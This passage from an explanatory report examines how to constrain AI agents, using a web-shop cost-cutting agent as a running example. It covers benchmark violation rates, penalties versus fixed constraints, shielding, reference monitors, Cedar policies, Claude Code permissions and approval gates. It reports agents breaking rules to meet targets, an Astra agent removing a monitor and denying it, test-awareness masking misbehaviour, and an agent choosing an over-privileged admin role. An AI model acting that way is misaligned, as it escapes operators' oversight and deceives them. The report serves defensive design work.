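If some models break the rules and others don't, operators might hope to solve the problem by choosing a well-trained model. The best evidence for this is Claude Opus 4.7's record on ODCV-Bench, where it faced the same scenarios and KPIs as the other models and broke no rules in 80 runs. A strong target therefore does not make violations inevitable.

Its true rate may still be above zero. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 8.81% on the chance that it would fail in a new scenario of the same kind. They count 40 scenarios rather than 80 runs, because the two wordings of a scenario are too alike to be independent tests. The bound is

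1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.81%

A model with a failure rate of 8.81% would still have a 2.5% chance of passing all 40 scenarios. The real rate may well be far lower. If the shop's agent met one such conflict a month, the chance of at least one violation within a year would be about 67% at a failure rate of 8.81% and about 1.2% at a rate of 0.1%. The shop can't tell from 40 scenarios which rate is closer to the truth.

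The benchmark also can't show which part of Anthropic's training produced the result, and Li and colleagues rule out such causal claims. Their comparison of model generations gives little reason to expect steady progress across the industry. The newer model had a higher violation rate in four of the nine families and a lower one in five. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases. Grok rose from 40.0% to 62.8% and GPT from 6.3% to 21.2%. Severity fell clearly in three other families. Claude Opus's violation rate fell from 1.3% to zero, a difference of one run.

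OpenAI's experience with Astra is a further reason for caution. In its safety overview, OpenAI described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. A month later, an Astra agent removed a monitor and denied it. The two reports are compatible because even rare failures will occur when a company runs agents on a very large number of tasks.

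Good test results may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra was aware of being tested so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The finding is about Astra, not Claude Opus 4.7, but the same doubt applies to any model that does well on synthetic scenarios.

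Li and colleagues still recommend better training that teaches agents to treat safety rules as limits on the available plans, not as penalties to weigh against the KPI. That would probably reduce the number of dangerous proposals, and an operator should prefer a model with no recorded violations to one that violates rules in 63% of stress tests. But the shop's owners want C to F withheld until someone agrees to them, and an agent that rarely violates rules would still be making that decision itself.

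## Fixed constraints inside the optimiser

A fixed constraint removes options C to F from the agent's choices. Designers often use a penalty instead, which lowers the agent's score whenever it weakens a protection. The two methods can lead to very different decisions, even though they look similar.

### Penalties and limits

Suppose the web shop's owners subtract 3,000 dollars a month from the agent's target for every control it weakens. Option D saves 2,000 dollars, so it scores −1,000 and the agent leaves encryption on. The agent rejects E and F for the same reason. But option C, keeping the logs for only 30 days, saves 4,000 dollars and still scores +1,000, so the agent goes ahead. It also removes the standby copy, which saves 9,000 dollars, even if the owners count that as weakening a control.

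| Rule | Changes the agent makes | Monthly saving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | A to F | 22,500 |
| Penalty of 3,000 per weakened control | A, B, C | 19,000 |
| Forbid C, D and F | A, B, E | 16,000 |
| Forbid everything except A | A | 6,000 |

The penalty keeps more of the savings than either ban, but it protects a control only when weakening that control would save less than the penalty. A penalty of $5,000 would also protect the logs, but only until the agent found a way to weaken them that saved $6,000.

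A penalty makes sense if the owners can put a price on the harm and are willing to bear it. If switching off encryption costs the shop 5,000 dollars a month in expected losses, as in the earlier example, a penalty of the same amount makes the agent account for that loss. The owners would need a similar figure for every control, and few companies could produce one.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are usually the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Sometimes no penalty gives the intended result. In the paper's example, an optimiser picks an angle *x* between 0 and 90 degrees to make cos *x* as small as possible while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is 30 degrees. If the limit is replaced with a penalty of *c* × sin *x*, no value of *c* makes the optimiser pick 30 degrees. It picks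 90 degrees for any *c* below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for any *c* above 1, which gives up all the benefit.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusts the penalty during training succeeded with 15 of its 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

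Their remaining argument is about accountability. Anyone can check whether the shop keeps its logs for 365 days, and changing the figure to 30 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from $5,000 to $3,500 has the same effect on the logs but looks like routine tuning. This may be the most important difference for owners who want a person to agree before security gets weaker, because someone tuning a penalty can make a security decision without noticing.

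### Limits on the average

Many controllers learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program finds by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual model of their task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state and the controller takes an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

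A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the model to Altman (1999). In its most common form, the task is to find the policy that

maximises E[Σ γ^*t* *r*(*t*)] subject to E[Σ γ^*t* *c*(*t*)] ≤ ξ

Here *r*(*t*) and *c*(*t*) are the reward and cost at step *t*, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ makes later steps count for less, and ξ is the bound the operator sets on total cost.

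Suppose the owners set a constraint that allows the shop's internal encryption to be off for an average of one day in a hundred, with no discounting. Switching encryption off saves about 67 dollars a day, so the best policy uses the whole allowance. Although an intruder needs only one day of readable traffic, this policy satisfies the constraint exactly while leaving the traffic readable on three or four days a year and saving about 240 dollars.

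Algorithms often handle the bound with a multiplier, λ. They look for the policy that maximises

reward − λ × (cost − ξ)

and adjust λ as they go, raising it while the cost exceeds the bound and lowering it towards zero when there is room to spare. The value at which λ settles is the price of the constraint, meaning the extra reward the shop would get from loosening the bound by one unit. In this example λ is 67 dollars, the saving from one more day without encryption. If λ stayed fixed below 67, it would be an ordinary penalty and the agent would switch encryption off every day. Fixed above 67, it would keep encryption on all the time.

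*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives an industrial version of the problem, in which a process must stay below a maximum temperature. The constrained model keeps the average cost of overheating across many runs below a threshold, but it doesn't rule out overheating in an individual run.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven versions of the constraint, and small differences between them matter. A bound on the expected cost at every step sounds strict, but it still lets the agent gamble. If the agent switches encryption off with a probability of 1% each day, the chance of at least one unencrypted day in a year is about 97%. The strictest versions require the actual cost to stay within its bound at every step with certainty:

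P(*c*(*t*) ≤ ξ) = 1 for every *t*

With ξ set to zero, encryption is never off. Constraints on confidentiality should hold at every step, because later good performance can't make up for a stolen customer list. For page load times, constraining the average is good enough, since a fast day partly makes up for a slow one.

### Shielding

To keep a rule at every step, a controller must avoid actions that break the rule now and also actions that leave it no way to keep the rule later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, handle this with a shield, a component that works out in advance which actions are safe. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose controller learns to save energy by opening and closing the inlet valve. The method has four steps:

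1. The designers write a simplified model of the tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The model leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the controller has to learn.
2. They state the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
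3. An algorithm treats the tank as an opponent that always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can keep the rule indefinitely, and it allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.
4. When the controller chooses an action, the shield lets it through if it is allowed and otherwise substitutes one that is.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Nobody wrote this limit into the rule. It follows from the fact that the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres. The computation took less than a second.

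A shield can also act before the controller chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions. This fits the definition of a fixed constraint more closely, because the controller never has an unsafe option to choose.

In a simulated driving task, a car with a shield that corrected its controller's unsafe choices never crashed, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. However, a controller corrected in this way may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training. An operator cannot infer from a clean record with the shield running that the controller would be safe without it.

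The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the real pipe delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the floor. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to models with uncertain probabilities. It proves that its shield always leaves at least one action available, and that any policy obeying the shield meets the safety specification even under the worst probabilities the model allows. The model must still cover the real system.

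The shop could use the same reasoning to set a minimum for option A. Suppose a new machine takes five minutes to start and traffic can grow by at most 20% in that time. The agent must then keep enough machines running to handle 120% of the current load. If an advertisement doubles the traffic in a minute, the assumption fails and the shop may go down despite the shield.

### Data-centre cooling at Google

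From 2016, Google's software recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without applying the changes by hand. Partly for this reason, by August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several sites, with fixed constraints in place of human approval of each change.

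Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It drops low-confidence actions and checks the rest against a list of limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the software breaks a limit anyway, the plant switches to a neutral state. Operators can take over at any time, in which case the older rule-based controls run the cooling.

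According to Gamble and Gao, cooling efficiency at launch was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Google had confined the software to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. So people still made decisions about safety when they set or widened the limits.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related controller in more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested it on the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. It chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on sensor readings. At each step, the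 software:

1. generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits;
2. used ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the 24 readings that would follow from each combination;
3. discarded any combination whose predicted readings came too close to a limit, leaving a wider margin where the ten networks disagreed more;
4. usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after allowing for uncertainty, but 5% of the time tried another promising one to gather data.

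Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction for some combination is 44.5°F. The software adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to that average. It keeps the combination if the standard deviation is 0.3°F, which brings the total to 44.8°F, but discards it if the standard deviation is 0.8°F, which brings the total to 45.3°F.

The limits on settings always held, because the software searched only settings within them. The limits on readings held only when the predictions were good enough. Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to get specific penalty values for these limits, and impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within them. In three-month trials, the controller kept within them most of the time, about as often as Trane's existing rules did. It used 9% less energy than those rules on the campus and 13% less in the commercial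 building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these results but describes them as two field experiments, not evidence of a lasting rollout.

Writing the limits was one of the hardest parts of the work. The building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but could not list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote were too tight, and others conflicted with each other. The engineers found these problems by running the controller, then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

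In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the master sensor showed 45°F. This was harmless and saved energy. But if the master sensor had been the faulty one, the controller could have let the water get too warm while every reading stayed within its limit. A security limit based on the number of alerts would have the same weakness, because a broken alarm reports no alerts.

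### Cooling since then

Recent work also supports using constraints rather than penalties. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This led to far fewer temperature violations than changing the reward did, and still saved substantial power. Researchers at Penn State built the operating range of each piece of cooling hardware into their model as a limit that their agent cannot break. They tested it on a simulated facility in Houston, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*.

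Evidence from live sites is thinner. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) calls the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres early-stage, and the review finds that deployment lags behind the algorithms. One exception comes from the vendor Phaidra (2026), which says its learning agent sets coolant temperatures in live AI data centres and cuts temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. Phaidra is now extending the agent across the liquid-cooled machines of the cloud company CoreWeave. Phaidra's claims come without independent measurements, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

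*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a cautious route to live use. Developers first build the safety limits in simulation and test the controller on real hardware. The controller then runs in "shadow mode" at a working data centre, where the system records its decisions without carrying them out, so operators can compare them with those of the existing controls. It then takes supervised control of some non-critical equipment. The shop could run its agent in shadow mode for a month and see how often it would have chosen C to F.

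### Protections that are hard to write as limits

Cooling is well suited to fixed constraints. The main danger is overheating, sensors measure temperature continuously, and engineers know roughly how hot is too hot. Some of the shop's protections are just as easy to express, such as keeping logs for 365 days, leaving encryption on and running at least one standby copy. Even option E could have a precise limit, with a merge allowed only if the firewall would admit no new connections afterwards.

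Each of these limits blocks one known kind of harm. An agent that must keep logs for 365 days could still reduce the storage bill by recording fewer events, which would leave little of use to an investigator. If the owners set a minimum number of recorded events, the agent might record less about each one. Incomplete limits cause the same trouble as an incomplete target, since the agent can still cut any protection they leave out.

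Allowing only option A avoids this problem but gives up savings of 16,500 dollars a month. The owners might have approved some of them, but a fixed constraint gives the agent no way to ask. Forbidding only C, D and F gives up just 6,500 dollars, but lets the agent merge firewall rules and remove the standby copy without asking anyone.

### When no allowed action exists

Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied the cooling controller's limits. The controller then handed control back to the existing rules, and an operator had to flip a switch before it could resume. This worked because the existing rules could run the building safely by themselves.

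Doing nothing usually leaves every protection as it was, but it isn't always a safe option for the shop's agent. Suppose the owners set reasonable limits requiring the agent to keep the site running, leave encryption on, and not touch encryption keys or certificates. Then a certificate expires, and the internal services start refusing one another's connections. The agent can restore the site only by switching off encryption or installing a new certificate, and either fix breaks a limit.

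The owners therefore need to decide in advance what happens in such cases. They could accept an outage until morning, pay someone to be on call, or let a separate program renew certificates. A shield's designers could discover this conflict before launch, but only if their model included the expiry date, because the algorithm would then classify the state just before midnight as unsafe.

### A rule in the prompt

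For many language-model agents, the only constraint is a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not weaken security". Wachi and colleagues consider natural-language constraints promising because people can express in words what they can't put into a formula. But such a sentence leaves every option open to the agent. It works more like a penalty of unknown size, which may vary between tasks, so the owners can't calculate how large a saving would lead the agent to break the rule. In tests, agents have already broken written rules to reach a target.

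An agent's owners have to change its tools to give it a real fixed constraint. They could replace the command line with a single function that takes a machine size from an approved list and applies it to the web servers at night. The agent could still write a plan to switch off encryption, but it couldn't carry it out. This holds only if the agent can't edit the function or the approved list and has no other access to the cloud provider's interface.

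## Rule sets the optimiser cannot change

Security specialists worked out how to keep a program from editing or bypassing its own restrictions long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs. An AI agent with a command line has the same access and abilities, even without malicious intent.

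### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor checks every access, without exception.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

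GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed this test. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but that check stopped whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf, such as reading a file. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because nobody could fully analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Hiring experts to attack a system was no substitute for analysis because, as Anderson pointed out, the system's security was still unknown if they found no way in.

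Suppose the shop has a reference monitor in front of the cloud provider's interface, and the agent tries option C:

1. The agent sends a command to keep audit logs for 30 days instead of 365, signed with its own digital key.
2. The interface works out from the key that the sender is the agent, whatever the command itself claims.
3. The monitor searches its rules for one that lets the agent change how long the logs last.
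4. It finds only a rule that lets the agent resize web servers at night, so it refuses.
5. The interface returns an error and records the attempt. The logs still last 365 days.

This fails if the agent also has a password for the storage system, because it could then delete old log files without sending a request to the monitor. It also fails if the agent can add its own rules, or if there are so many rules that nobody noticed one that permits the change.

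Identifying who is making a request matters as much as the rules. Anderson's design assumes that the system identifies every user correctly, and leaves that job to other measures. If an agent on an engineer's laptop uses the engineer's own login, the monitor treats its request to shorten the logs as an administrator's and allows the change. The agent therefore needs its own identity.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

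*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection. One is least privilege, which underlies AWS's advice to grant only the permissions a task requires. Restricting permissions limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Microsoft applies the principle to agents in its cloud security benchmark, warning that if an agent's tool has excessive permissions, an attacker who takes it over could use it to reach other systems.

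Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how someone at the company asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing. The agent picked a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch, but an agent without permission to assign roles could not have made the change. The shop's agent needs to read the load on the web servers and change their size, so it doesn't need permission to assign roles.

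Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one where feasible. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. If both keys are in files the agent can read, the second key adds almost no protection.

### Who may change the rules

An agent that isn't allowed to shorten the logs could still do so in two steps if it can edit the rule that forbids it. Changing a rule is therefore a security-relevant decision and needs its own rule. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether he could ever open a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the list of people with access, whether he may change who may change that list, and so on.

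One way to control who can change a file's access list is self control, where the list also names the people who may edit it, starting with whoever created the file. This suits agents badly, because an agent that created a copy of the customer database would then decide who could read the copy. It also causes trouble among people, because if the creator falls ill, a manager may be unable to give a colleague access.

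Under hierarchical control, each list has a higher list that names who may edit it. The chain ends in a first list that governs itself. The shop's cloud account could look like this:

| Level | What it permits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rules | Resizing web servers at night | The two administrators |
| The administrators' rules | Editing the agent's rules | The owner of the account |
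| The owner's login | Everything in the account | Whoever has the password and the security key |

On AWS the owner's login is the root user, and the ordinary permission rules inside the account don't restrict it. No further rule can protect this level, so the shop has to protect it physically. Software can copy a stored password, so the shop could also require a hardware security key for the login and lock that key in a safe. The shop must also keep the agent from resetting the password through the owner's email.

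Hierarchical control concentrates power at the top, and Saltzer and Schroeder object that nothing checks how people there use it. Their remedy is a prescript, an extra condition that applies when someone edits an access list. The system might record who made the change, delay it for a day, or hold it until a second person attempts the same change or one designated person sends a signal. They wrote that the idea was barely developed in existing systems.

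The shop could let one administrator tighten the agent's rules alone but require both to loosen them. Changes would also need to take effect at once. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that systems often save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, so a program may keep its access after someone withdraws it. Older versions of Claude Code had a similar problem. Administrators could switch off its auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces the user, but sessions already in that mode stayed in it until they ended. Anthropic says running sessions now leave the mode when the new setting reaches them.

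### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements can enforce only some kinds of rule. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if three things are true:

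- Each run of the program keeps or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of how other runs might have gone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. They rule out bad events, such as a deleted log, but don't guarantee good ones. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the seller provides the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller may do nothing.

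| Rule for the shop | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never keep logs for less than 365 days | Yes | Refusing the command leaves the setting alone |
| Send nothing outside after reading customer records | Yes | The monitor has to remember one fact |
| Renew every certificate eventually | No | Renewal could always come later, so no moment counts as a violation |
| Restore the site within ten minutes of a failure | No | The monitor can't stop the clock |
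| Let no message depend on customer records | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the message would have said if the records had been different |

The rule about sending is one of Schneider's examples, adapted to the shop. The monitor starts in a state where the agent may both read and send. The first time the agent reads a customer record, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it blocks anything the agent tries to send. This also prevents messages from revealing customer records, but only by blocking harmless messages too.

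The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The ten-minute rule meets all of them, and a monitor can detect the violation when the ten minutes are up, but stopping the agent then does not bring the site back.

The monitors in *More Enforceable Security Policies* can suppress an action without stopping the program or insert actions of their own, and they can enforce every rule on Schneider's list and some others. However, a monitor that renewed certificates would need access to them, and the extra code would make the monitor harder to verify. The shop would probably do better to give renewal to a separate program and keep the monitor simple.

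Schneider's result means that several monitors working together enforce all their separate rules, so the shop can write and check the rule about logs without considering the one about encryption. Adding a monitor can never give the agent more freedom, but it can block actions the agent needs to take.

### Rules as code, and how to check them

Many programs have their access rules scattered through their own code, where they are hard to find and review. *Cedar* (2024) presents a language for keeping such rules separate. The program sends each request to Cedar's evaluation engine, which decides whether the rules allow it. A Cedar rule has an effect, such as permitting or forbidding. It also has a scope, which states who may do what to which resource, and it can have further conditions. The shop's rule for option A might read:

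```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"cost-agent",
  action == Action::"resize",
  resource in Group::"web-servers"
) when {
  (context.hour >= 22 || context.hour < 6)
  && context.cpus >= 4
};
```

The symbol || means "or" and && means "and". The agent may resize a web server between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., as long as the server keeps at least four processors.

Suppose an administrator tidies the rule by removing the inner brackets. In Cedar, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the condition now means "after 10 p.m., or before 6 a.m. with at least four processors". In a quick test at 2 a.m. with a two-processor machine, Cedar still correctly refuses the request, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

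Automated reasoning can find it. *Cedar* gives this kind of check as an example of what the language makes possible, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the tool that translates the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then looks for an hour and a number of processors such that

new rule permits the request AND old rule does not

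The solver finds a solution such as hour = 23 and processors = 1. The two rules give different results whenever the hour is 22 or 23 and the machine has fewer than four processors. If the solver had found none, the administrator would know that the new rule permits nothing the old one refused. The shop could use the same check to decide which edits need both administrators.

The translation is sound, complete and decidable, so the analysis misses no real difference, reports no false one and always reaches an answer. This is consistent with the finding that no algorithm can settle every question about who might eventually gain access. That finding applies to unlimited sequences of changes to the rules, while Cedar's analysis compares fixed sets of rules.

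Cedar's designers also modelled the language in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved important properties of its design. These proofs are close to the analysis Anderson wanted a small monitor to allow. But a proof about the language doesn't show that the shop wrote the right rules in it.

Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, perhaps because the request doesn't include the hour. Ignoring a rule that permits something leads to an unnecessary refusal, which someone will soon notice. But suppose the shop has one rule permitting the agent to do anything and another forbidding changes to the logs. If the second rule causes an error, the first still permits the change. This is another reason to list what is safe, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, rather than what is dangerous.

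### Claude Code's rules and their exceptions

Claude Code has three kinds of rules that its users can edit. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, even "bypass permissions", which skips nearly all other checks. An ask rule makes the program stop and ask the user, even in auto mode. An allow rule lets an action run without asking the user. In auto mode, the program applies these rules before the automated reviewer sees an action, so the reviewer never sees actions that an allow rule covers. If no rule applies, the mode determines what happens next.

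Auto mode also has "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The reviewer should never approve these actions, even if the user asks for them, and an organisation can add others to the list. A user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A hard deny is weaker than a deny rule in one respect, because it depends on a language model recognising the action.

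Ordinary users can't change some settings. Administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. A settings file inside a project can't switch on auto mode or the bypass mode. This is sensible because the agent works on the project's files and might otherwise loosen its own supervision by editing one.

Most of the loosening comes from users. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. In 5% of cases the rules allowed any shell command, and in another 43% they allowed any command starting with the name of an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is practically equivalent to the first, because a Python program can delete files, edit firewall rules or start any other program. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only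 of those who had written rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had rules that permitted nearly everything. That share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Users had other ways to avoid questions. About 62% had used the bypass mode or told the program not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, and they describe people writing code, perhaps often on machines where little could go wrong. An administrator of a payment service may well be more careful. But the figures show that people may remove a rule that interrupts their work if they are free to do so. The shop should therefore not let the engineer waiting for the agent's results write exceptions to its rules.

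### Coarse rules and the demand for exceptions

One argument for the exceptions engineers want is that a ban on all firewall changes also blocks merges that only tidy the firewall's rules. After a few such refusals, an administrator may decide that the ban is useless and let the agent edit the firewall freely, which would give less protection than a moderate restriction.

Schneider accepts part of this criticism. He argues that rules that refer only to an operating system's basic operations often only approximate what people want. He proposes writing rules in terms of the application and its current state. The earlier limit for option E, which allows a firewall merge only if it admits no new connections, is such a rule. Under it, the agent could do harmless merges immediately and leave the others to an administrator.

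Exceptions can be narrow too. The shop could give each one an expiry date and, before granting it, use the solver to list what the exception would newly permit. An administrator who sees that a proposed exception covers every command on the machine will probably ask for a narrower one. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter and suspends such broad permissions, but they return as soon as the user switches to another mode.

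These measures make rules less annoying, but somebody still has to write the rules, and precise ones take more work than crude ones. Garner Health, a company with 550 employees, made auto mode its standard partly to stop depending on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. A language-model reviewer can consider circumstances that no rule mentions. But it can't meet Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can analyse such a model completely, so it is safer as an addition to fixed rules than as a replacement for them.

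Precise rules also have gaps. A rule against sending data works only if its author has identified every way to send it, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. For an agent with a command line, the ways to send data include email, uploads, web requests and shared folders.

Finally, some decisions depend on facts that the monitor doesn't have. Whether the shop can safely remove its standby copy may depend on next week's sale, or on how much the owners trust the main system after its last failure. A rule can stop the agent from removing the copy, but a person has to decide whether saving $9,000 a month is worth the risk.

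## Approval gates and what an approval covers

With an approval gate, the web shop's agent can propose removing the standby copy, and an owner who knows about next week's sale can refuse. But the gate protects the shop only if the action that runs is the one the owner approved, and an approval such as "go ahead with the firewall change" leaves much of the action unspecified.

### The parts of an approval

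A valid approval has five parts. For option E, which merges 400 firewall rules into 60, they might look like this:

| Part | The shop's approval of option E | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | One of the two administrators, using her own login | The agent approves its own request |
| Which exact action | Replace the live rules with the 60 rules in one particular file | The agent applies a different file |
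| On what evidence | A list of every connection the new rules would add or remove | She approves a description that is wrong |
| In which state of the system | Version 17 of the live rules | The change undoes someone else's work |
| Until when | 6 p.m. today, for one use | The agent uses the approval again in March |

The fourth part is easy to overlook. Take the earlier harmless merge, in which one rule replaces the four that let machines 1 to 4 connect to the customer database:

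1. At 10 a.m. the agent proposes the merge. The administrator sees that the access is identical and approves.
2. At 11 a.m. a colleague finds malware on machine 3 and deletes its rule.
3. At noon the agent makes the approved change, and machine 3 can reach the customer database again.

The approval failed because it covered the command but not the version of the rules the administrator had compared it with. She made no mistake, and the agent did exactly what she approved.

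The same result can also occur if the approval refers to the new rules only by a file name, because the agent can edit the file after the review. Including the file's hash in the approval prevents this. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. Option E therefore needs two checks just before it runs, one on the new file and one on the live rules.

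### Older rules for controlling changes

Organisations were controlling changes to their systems long before AI agents began proposing them. Under control CM-3 in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, an organisation considers how each proposed change of a controlled type would affect security, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. An optional addition uses software to block the change until the required approvals arrive and to flag requests that have waited too long.

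Control CM-5 restricts who can make changes. CM-3 achieves little without it, because an agent with an administrator's permissions can skip the request and make the change. For the most sensitive commands, AC-3(2) adds dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs. NIST intends this mainly as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

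If an agent works under an engineer's login and the same engineer approves its request, the record contains a request and an approval, but only one person has looked at the change. A two-person rule should therefore require two people to review the change, not counting the agent.

### Guarded Commits

Before agents, the programmer who approved a change to shared code usually also held the login that carried it out. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that an agent may now hold that login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the change can go ahead without the approval. Their design gives the login to a separate program, the adapter, which checks a stored approval before it acts:

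1. When a job starts, the software fixes the plan, the version of the approval policy and the earlier decisions that count.
2. The reviewer sees a set of evidence, and the software saves a copy.
3. The software adds the decision to a ledger, a record that accepts new entries but no edits. The entry includes a hash of the exact item the reviewer approved.
4. The adapter carries out the action only if four conditions hold. The route the job took must include the required approval, the reviewer must have decided under the policy and ledger fixed in step 1, the item must match its hash, and any reused or automatic decision must meet extra conditions of its own.

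The first condition matters when a job can take several routes. If the shop lets small merges skip the reviewer, an approval given on the main route doesn't cover a large merge that took the route meant for small ones. The hash would detect an edit to the file of new rules. But none of the four conditions checks the live firewall, so the adapter could still restore machine 3's access.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the check on routes with 999 artificial plans. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan in which an approval was missing, of the wrong kind, or present on only some routes. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. They used these records to estimate how many reviews the software could skip by reusing an earlier decision in a matching case, and how often the reused decision would differ from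 what the person had decided.

| Type of decision | Reviews skipped by reuse | Decisions that differ | Reviews skipped by reuse and automatic rules | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Matching cases were rare among code changes, and firewall merges are probably no more repetitive, so the shop should expect to review nearly every one afresh. In the translation work, the automatic rule skipped review for short, low-risk passages that had passed several checks, but in about 63% of the extra cases it skipped, the person had decided differently. Some of those people may only have been polishing a sentence rather than correcting an error. Even so, the shop should test any exemption for "small" merges against its past decisions before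 relying on it.

The study did not compare the design with an approval system in use, nor did it cover gates with more than one approver, such as dual authorisation. It also assumes that the operator can keep the login away from the agent. But Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

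### KedgeFlow

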